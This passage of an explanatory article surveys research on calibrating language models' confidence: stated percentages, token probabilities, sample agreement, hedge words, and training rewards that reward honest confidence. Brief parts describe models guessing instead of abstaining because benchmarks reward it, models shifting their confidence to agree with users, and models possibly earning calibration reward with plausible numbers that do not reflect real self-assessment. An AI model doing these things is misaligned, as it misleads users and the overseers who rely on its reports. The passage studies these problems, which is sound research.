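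The preference for round numbers seems to come partly from the digits themselves. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' answers stayed close to the top instead of spreading over the new range. A scale from 0 to 20, where each step is worth five percentage points, worked better than the usual one for every model. Models use about that level of precision anyway. On a measure of how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the confidence retains, where 1 means all of it, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. The gains are modest, and shortening the scale doesn't always help. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that going from 0–100 to 0–9 made the clustering worse and left the practical results about the same.

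Michael and colleagues found less rounding in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In their life-expectancy test, 61% of the reasoning models' confidences were multiples of five, compared with 91% for ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' confidences also followed the true probabilities more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

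### The probabilities behind the digits

When a model writes "95", it has computed a probability for every digit that could have stood in each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to replace the written number with an average over the alternatives:

$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of two answers. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.80, 8 with 0.15 and 7 with 0.05, which contributes 87.5 points to the weighted confidence. The units digit is 5 with probability 0.70, 0 with 0.20 and 8 with 0.10, which adds 4.3, for a total of 91.8%. For the second answer, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.99 and 8 with 0.01, and the units digit is 5 with 0.70 and 8 with 0.30, for a total of 95.8%. The text is the same in both cases,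 but the model gave a lower tens digit more probability in the first.

The formula is approximate because the model computed its probabilities for the units digit after it wrote the 9, and they might differ after an 8. An exact average would need a separate run for each possible tens digit. The tens digit dominates the sum, so the error is probably small. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as its own token, which not every model does.

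Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the weighted figure with several alternatives on four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the topics of questions, and one on whether products match a search. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is roughly the average accuracy of the remaining answers as one discards more of the least confident ones. The costs below are relative to asking for the label alone.

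| Method (Qwen3-32B, no reasoning) | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 | No |
| Stated confidence, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Two best guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 | No |
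| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 | No |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 | No |

Weighting the digits raised the AUARC by 0.023 with no extra resources and increased the number of distinct values per task from a dozen or fewer to at least 630. On the film reviews, the company in the example above would now reach 98% accuracy by passing on 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Calibration hardly changed, so the benefit comes from being able to set finer thresholds.

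The repair needs the probabilities of the digits, which a text interface doesn't show. But the table shows that someone with only text could do almost as well on these tasks. Averaging four stated confidences gave nearly the same AUARC but took four times the compute. Asking for two guesses, each with its own confidence, gave the best AUROC and ECE, perhaps because a model that has to name an alternative must leave some probability for it. It didn't reduce the clustering, though, and 93% of the confidences still fell on five values.

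### Where stated confidence fails

The worst results come from small models and hard questions. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the clearest case. Six of the seven small models tested stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the questions, and two never gave a low figure in over 500 attempts. Confidence scores that hardly ever change cannot identify errors, even after recalibration.

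*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on the same questions. On one dataset where Gemma-3-4B answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, its expected calibration error was 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probability. On easier datasets the difference was usually small and sometimes favoured stated confidence. The gap was widest where the model's probabilities were spread out, which is where a warning would have been most useful. Some models also failed to give a usable number. After a small change in the prompt's wording, Mistral-7B almost never produced a machine-readable confidence on three of the five datasets.

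Grimbly found a similar pattern in African languages. The study tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that professionals translated from English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two were about equal. Asking for a confidence sometimes changed the answer, so Grimbly judged each signal on the answers that came with it. Stated confidence still had the higher error on questions where both prompts led to the same answer.

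Stated confidence was also close to useless for ranking answers in the African languages, with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.71 in English. Token probability did better, at 0.60 and 0.82. A correction fitted separately to each language reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.04, but the AUROC stayed near chance. Even using token probability to choose which questions to answer, a model that had to keep its error rate at the English level could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, compared with 50.8% under a perfect ranking of the same answers.

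It's unclear from the study how much of this comes from the languages and how much from difficulty. The models were right about half as often in the African languages as in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same in both, most of the gap in AUROC disappeared for both signals. On a second benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the extra calibration error of stated confidence was small. The safer reading is that stated confidence doesn't fall far enough when questions are too hard for a model, and that speakers of languages with little training text meet this problem more often. The results don't show that stated confidence always does worse in African languages.

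A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Xia and colleagues asked GPT-4o in seven ways how confident it was in the same answer, varying the scale and whether the prompt used words such as "certainty" or "probability". Its stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Token scores also depend on the preceding text, but stated confidence was the most sensitive of the five methods in this comparison.

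Stated confidence can also be too stable. On the "Ovary" question, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.90 however the answer was written, while its token score varied. A good measure should be stable across wordings, but GPT-4o also gave 0.95 to the wrong answer, the Fallopian tube.

### Where it does as well or better

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The ECE of stated confidence was close to that of token probability and often slightly lower. But the comparison may favor stated confidence, because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether C is right.

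One would expect token probability to work poorly for translation, since a model may split probability between two equally good words. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested this on translations from English into five languages, with errors marked by human annotators. They asked two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, how confident they were in each word, without mentioning that the translation was their own.

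The F1 score for error detection is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Every method did poorly. With Llama3-70B, the best method was asking for one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which scored 0.17, compared with 0.12 for token probability and 0.06 for random guessing. With Aya23, the same labels scored 0.10, below token probability at 0.12.

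The labels were much better calibrated than numbers. Converted to values from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the labels had an ECE of 0.12 for Aya23 and 0.09 for Llama3-70B, while numerical confidences had 0.26 and 0.24. Token probability was close to the labels, at 0.15 and 0.10. The entropy of the next-token distribution, which cannot be read from the text, was the best calibrated, at 0.06 and 0.05.

Marashian and colleagues found little or no correlation between the uncertainty the models stated and the uncertainty their probabilities implied. Because the two signals are about equally good and nearly unrelated, they probably catch different errors. A system that uses both might therefore do better than one that uses either alone, but the experiment did not test a combination.

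### Asking the same question again

The other route needs no self-assessment. Someone asks the question n times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and counts the k answers in the largest group. The share of answers in that group is the sample agreement, and its standard error follows from the formula for a proportion:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat{a}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n}}$$

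If 7 of 10 sampled answers agree, the agreement is 0.70 and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. A 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so ten samples can't reliably distinguish a model that would give this answer half the time from one that would give it 85% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 samples. An interface that returned the probabilities of a one-word answer would provide the same information after a single run.

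Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model picks uniformly at random among four options, each option has a true share of 0.25. But in four draws, the most common option has an average share of 0.53, because it is identified only after the draws. The bias shrinks with more samples, and a calibration curve fitted on questions with known answers can correct for it.

Agreement between repeated answers also depends on the temperature. At a lower temperature, the answers agree more often even though the model has no more information, and at zero they are nearly always identical. Companies rarely tell users what temperature their chat products use. Users also have to start a new conversation each time, because otherwise the earlier answers stay in the model's context and it may repeat them.

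In the comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement among four samples came last of five methods, with an AUROC of 0.573. It had looked like the best method when they joined the points on the accuracy-rejection curve with straight lines, as much published code does, which gave an AUARC of 0.808. But four samples allow at most four levels of agreement, so the curve has only a few real points, and the lines between them represent thresholds that no one could set. Drawing the curve in steps, which counts only the thresholds that exist, lowered the AUARC to 0.683. The score for stated confidence also fell, but much less, and the score for token probability did not change.

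### Ten answers to hard science questions

A much larger test had the opposite result. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 long answers from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from seven datasets, 250 from each, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The models answered every prompt ten times, writing out their reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, they judged each option separately as right or wrong, so they could not simply favour the first option or the letter A.

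Müller and colleagues then compared four measures of confidence:

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Share of the ten answers that agree | Best calibrated; higher agreement meant higher accuracy |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a probability after its answer | A few high values; little relation to accuracy in most models |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | Close to 1.0 for most answers in several models |
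| Claim-conditioned probability | Product of per-token scores that ignore mere rewording | Close to zero for long answers |

The last measure is meant to solve the wording problem at each token. It calculates the share of the probability that went to alternatives that would have kept the meaning, then multiplies these shares over the whole answer. Like the plain product of token probabilities, the result shrinks as the answer grows, and a single misjudged alternative can make it unreliable.

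P(True) had done well on short factual answers in the study by Xia and colleagues. It may have failed here because the judgement comes after long reasoning, and a model that has just generated reasoning for an answer tends to rate that answer as true. The one partial exception for stated confidence was in the gpt-oss reasoning models, where it tracked accuracy better, especially on the harder datasets.

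Two differences may explain why agreement ranked first here and last on the classification tasks. Ten samples give finer values than four, and a written argument can go wrong in more places than a one-word label, so an uncertain model has more chances to reach different answers. Reasoning is at best part of the explanation. When Merdjanovska and colleagues turned reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.573 to 0.622 for Qwen3-32B but fell slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

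Agreement was also easy to measure on the benchmark, because every answer ended in a verdict or a number and a program could count matches. For an essay or medical advice, someone would first have to decide which answers mean the same thing, and Müller and colleagues warn that this may make the method impractical. Generating ten long answers to each question would also be too slow and expensive for most products.

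### Agreement on a wrong answer

Like semantic entropy, sample agreement misses errors that a model makes consistently, and taking more samples doesn't help. If a model repeats a misconception with probability 0.97, a thousand samples would put the agreement at 0.97 with a standard error of about 0.005, which only measures very precisely how consistently the model gives the wrong answer.

In the African-language study, Grimbly increased the number of samples from 10 to 40 for three models, and the AUROC rose by at most 0.024. With either number, no set of African-language answers selected by agreement had an error rate as low as in English. If noise had been the main problem, four times as many samples should have helped more. The models evidently made some of the errors consistently.

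Stated confidence doesn't have to fail on the same questions as agreement between samples. A model can give the same answer every time and still write that it is only 60% sure, for example because sources often disagree on the topic. It is doubtful that models do this reliably, given how seldom they use the lower half of the scale. Still, the possibility makes the two measures worth combining. Agreement between samples should never count as independent confirmation, because all the samples come from one model with one set of training data.

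### What "probably" is worth

Models often hedge without being asked, and hedges are the only sign of doubt most readers will see. To test whether hedges are calibrated, researchers have to turn them into numbers.

The simplest way to recover uncertainty from text is to fix the vocabulary in advance. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with a numerical range for each, such as 0.3 to 0.4 for "Unlikely", 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely" and 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". The six labels in the translation study work the same way. Fixed labels make scoring easy, but they measure how a model uses a scale it was given, and most users never see that scale.

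For free text, a second model usually acts as the reader. It sees the answer and estimates how probable the wording makes the claim sound, from 0 to 1. This score is the answer's decisiveness. "Kennedy won" might score 1.0 and "It was probably Kennedy" 0.7. Comparing decisiveness with accuracy gives ordinary calibration. Comparing it with sample agreement gives a measure of faithful calibration, where d is the decisiveness of each of N answers and â its agreement:

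$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |d_i - \hat{a}_i|$$

If 8 of 10 samples name Kennedy, the flat statement is off by 0.2 and the hedged one by 0.1. But an agreement of 0.80 from ten samples has a standard error of 0.13, so both gaps are too noisy to judge a single answer. Averaging over many answers only partly solves this, because the formula counts errors in both directions as positive and they can't cancel out. A perfectly faithful model whose true agreement was always 0.80 would still show a mean gap of about 0.1.

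The other difficulty is that models and people can attach different probabilities to the same word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near a half.

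Models also gave "probable", "likely", "improbable" and "unlikely" higher probabilities than people did. If a model's use of "unlikely" matches the probability it gave for the word, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will imagine a smaller risk than the model estimated. But the human studies are decades old, and usage may have changed since.

People also give opposite words probabilities that add up to less than 100%. Their average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to 84%. The midpoints of the fixed ranges for "Likely" and "Unlikely" above add up to 100%, so at least one midpoint must be higher than an average reader would assume.

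Some models aren't even consistent with themselves. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and later asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points, the error they would have made by answering 50 every time.

"Probably" has no fixed value that a scorer could look up, because its meaning depends on who reads it and on the claim it is attached to. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they believed than when it accompanied one they doubted. The effect was much larger than in people. A model that scores decisiveness may likewise rate the same hedge as more confident when the model agrees with the answer.

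## How does training change calibration?

Developers train a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences and automatically checked answers. Pretraining directly rewards calibrated token probabilities, but post-training usually doesn't.

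### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain context, the training text has one word 70% of the time and a second word 30% of the time. If the model gives the first word probability p and the second 1 − p, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

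Suppose only two words can come next, the first appears 70% of the time, and a model gives it probability p. The average log loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, because at 0.99 each appearance of the second word produces a loss of 4.6. If the first word's true frequency is q, the slope of the average loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. Log loss is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit, so near-certainty in the wrong token can produce an arbitrarily large loss.

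Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole responses in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take every response whose probability under the model is above some threshold, and compare the total probability of these responses with how often they occur in the training text. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so the model isn't yet at a minimum. Requiring the two to match is a weaker condition than requiring a low expected calibration error (ECE), because it covers only one threshold.

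Even perfect calibration of this kind leads to errors. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training text, so log loss is lowest when it spreads probability over many dates. The decoder then picks one, which is usually wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

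### What happens after pretraining

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, with a 70% chance that the first is right and a 30% chance that the second is. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the first answer with probability π, its expected reward is

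$$0.7\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\pi$$

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the first right 70% of the time and the second right the other 30%, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. Choosing the first answer 70% of the time would earn an average of 0.58, and always choosing it would earn 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing the first answer towards 1, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which weakens this push.

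The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base model assigned to the answer letters had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. The comparison covered only one model and one kind of question, but people have often cited it as if it applied generally.

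Müller and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with open models from five providers and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They gave every model three worked examples in the prompt, so that base models would understand the task, and restricted the output to the answer letters. ECE often rose after instruction tuning, but by very different amounts. More consistently, instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter, though some Mistral models were exceptions. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same concentration, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed less. The results varied more with the provider than with the model's size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the providers' training methods explain the differences.

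If instruction tuning raises accuracy and also pushes every probability towards 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) may barely change, even though the probabilities have become less useful for finding errors.

Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect in the Qwen3 family. The post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models at every size, whether the confidence came from token probabilities, stated numbers or hedging words. The two studies used different tests. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a confidence in a fixed format, which puts base models at a disadvantage because they haven't been trained to follow such formats. Müller and colleagues removed most of that disadvantage and measured the probability of a single letter. Qwen3 may also be unusual, since it was one of the exceptions among the reasoning models that Müller and colleagues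 tested.

The evidence shows that instruction tuning usually makes the probabilities of answer letters more extreme, but it doesn't support the broader claim by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that post-training degrades calibration. The effect on stated confidence is less clear, partly because base models are too poor at stating their confidence to allow much comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point to two side effects of training on conversations. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, and training on human preferences can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

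### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that assistants keep guessing because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2. Abstaining therefore never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a made-up fact.

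They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer with a chance p of being right is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at a 20% chance | Expected score at an 80% chance |
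|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because otherwise a cautious model could score best under one unstated penalty and a bolder model under another. They also want these penalties added to the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate test of hallucinations (plausible falsehoods produced by a model).

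### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual test that does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also has a "hallucination rate":

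$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In November 2026, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some leading models therefore give a wrong answer about half the time or more when they don't know a fact, while others nearly always decline or answer only in part.

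The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its rate was therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

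The rate doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers and gets exactly 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and under this scoring it should answer every question, for a net score of 20 instead of the 0 it would get by abstaining. But all 40 of its failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions, so its hallucination rate is 100%. The rate also has no category for a wrong answer that came with a warning such as "I'm only 30% sure".

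Two figures with the same name may not be comparable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% and later 2%, while Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. A gap that large is more likely to come from different questions and definitions than from measurement error.

Guessing can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the guessing rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 59%, but the firm revised its questions in October, so this isn't necessarily a rise. The drop to 51% complicates the incentive argument, because it suggests that scoring that rewards guessing gives developers a reason to tolerate it but evidently doesn't prevent them from reducing it.

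Adding abstention to a leaderboard is also difficult, because a model's score can then fall when it gets more answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, and non-hallucination 5%. If non-hallucination is 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions contributes 10.04 points. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention would raise this to 10.28, as intended. But replacing an abstention with a right answer would lower it to 10.00, because the 12 wrong answers would then be a larger share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

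### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written norms are stricter than most benchmarks. In its constitution, which sets out how Claude models should think and act, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This covers both standards of calibration, because it applies to how well Claude's confidence fits the evidence and how accurately Claude expresses that confidence.

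OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in October 2026 and made honesty and transparency one of its five values. The first version, from May 2024, was more specific about uncertainty. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking resembles a scoring rule without the numbers. It places abstaining above a wrong answer, whereas right-or-wrong benchmarks score the two the same. But because the ranking doesn't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, a model can't use it to work out how sure it should be before answering.

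Neither norm shows how the models behave, and neither developer gave calibration results in the reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed.

### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put calibration into the reward itself. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

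$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and about 0.24 if it states 95%. An answer with a 30% chance would earn at most 0.09 on average.

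Some proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers when used here. If log loss replaced the squared error, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 40% would have an expected reward of 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would earn more by writing nonsense whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The squared error avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

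The reward doesn't teach the model to abstain. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model honestly states 20%, which is more than the zero it would earn by abstaining. The model therefore learns to guess and report low confidence, and someone else has to decide what confidence is too low to act on.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could not answer many of them reliably. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

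| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
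| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

When training rewarded only correctness, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors, and its calibration on unfamiliar questions was worse than the base model's. The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, it roughly halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large.

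On familiar questions, token probability had the best AUROC of any method, although its ECE was bad and Damani and colleagues dismiss it as a poor baseline. A monitor with access to the token probabilities of those answers could have ranked them by likely correctness slightly better than by using the stated confidence of a model trained to report it.

### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled confidences from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

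Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 almost every time and 0.30 once in a thousand times. The push towards 0.30 is about 90 times weaker than if the model output 0.30 once in ten times. When trained with the reward Damani and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B mostly shifted between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

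To improve calibration, CalibSFT adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the share of right answers to that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% of the answers are right, the target is 0.70 for the right ones and 0.20 for the wrong ones, which averages 0.40 over all 50 responses. The training set uses each target value equally often, so the model practices using the whole scale. The model learns confidence from every response but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

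Wang and colleagues tested five reinforcement learning methods for this stage on eight sets of mathematical problems like those in training and eight unfamiliar sets, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. One method, ReDoubt, first trains the model to answer correctly, then freezes that ability and trains only the model's confidence.

| Training (Qwen3-8B) | AUROC, familiar | ECE | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE |
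|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Joint reward (Damani and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Joint reward after CalibSFT | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Separate stages (ReDoubt) | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Separate stages after CalibSFT | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

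Separating the goals did slightly worse than the joint reward on familiar problems but had a lower calibration error on unfamiliar ones. Starting from CalibSFT improved AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) for all five methods without lowering average accuracy. Even the best combination still had an ECE of about 0.18 on unfamiliar questions, twice the best figure on familiar ones. A developer who trains a model on mathematics therefore can't assume that its confidence percentages will be as well calibrated on history questions.

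### A report of doubt or a plausible number?

A model trained in this way might assess its own answer and report the result, or it might learn that it gets about 40% of a certain kind of question right and report 40% each time. Both methods would earn a good calibration score on familiar questions. The difference matters when the questions change, or when a monitor wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

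Some of the results fit the second explanation. CalibSFT alone reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar questions but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model stated lower confidence overall but became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model could get much of the reward just by lowering its confidence whenever a paragraph was missing. A separate classifier that read only the question and the solution did almost as well on familiar questions as the model's own stated confidence. When they trained on mathematics instead, the classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. A model can therefore score well on familiar questions without special access to its own doubt.

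Wang and colleagues also report that, after CalibSFT, a model's average confidence on each dataset followed its accuracy much more closely. With the joint reward, the correlation on mathematics rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This is useful, but a model that had learned just one confidence value for each kind of question would produce the same result.

A better test compares several answers to the same question. If the stated confidence depends only on the kind of question, it will be the same for right and wrong answers. Damani and colleagues found some evidence that it also depends on the answer. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, and the weighted vote was right more often than a simple majority. Equal confidences would not have changed the result, so the stated confidences must have contained some information about the individual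 answers.

They also checked whether the model's confidences in contradictory answers were coherent. If only one answer can be right, the average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1, so giving 70% to each of two incompatible answers is inconsistent. The totals were close to 1 on familiar questions but often higher on unfamiliar ones.

Researchers could also change what a model knows without changing the type of question, by teaching it half of a set of obscure birthdays and asking about all of them. If the model reports its own uncertainty, its confidence should rise only for the birthdays it has learned, whereas a general confidence level for birthday questions would rise for all of them or none. Another check is to test whether one model's stated confidence predicts a second model's errors as well as its own. If it does, that confidence probably reflects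 how hard the question looks.

The answer may lie between the two explanations. When Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their own success, the models' confidence on unfamiliar questions followed how consistently they gave the same answer. This consistency is a real property of the model, not just a number learned for a type of question, but it differs from the chance of being right.

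## What do providers return, and why do they hold some of it back?

Most of the calibration experiments described so far used open-weight models, where researchers could read every token probability. With a commercial model, they can see only what the provider returns through its API, the interface other software uses to call the model. OpenAI's most capable models return no token probabilities, and other providers differ in what they allow.

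### OpenAI

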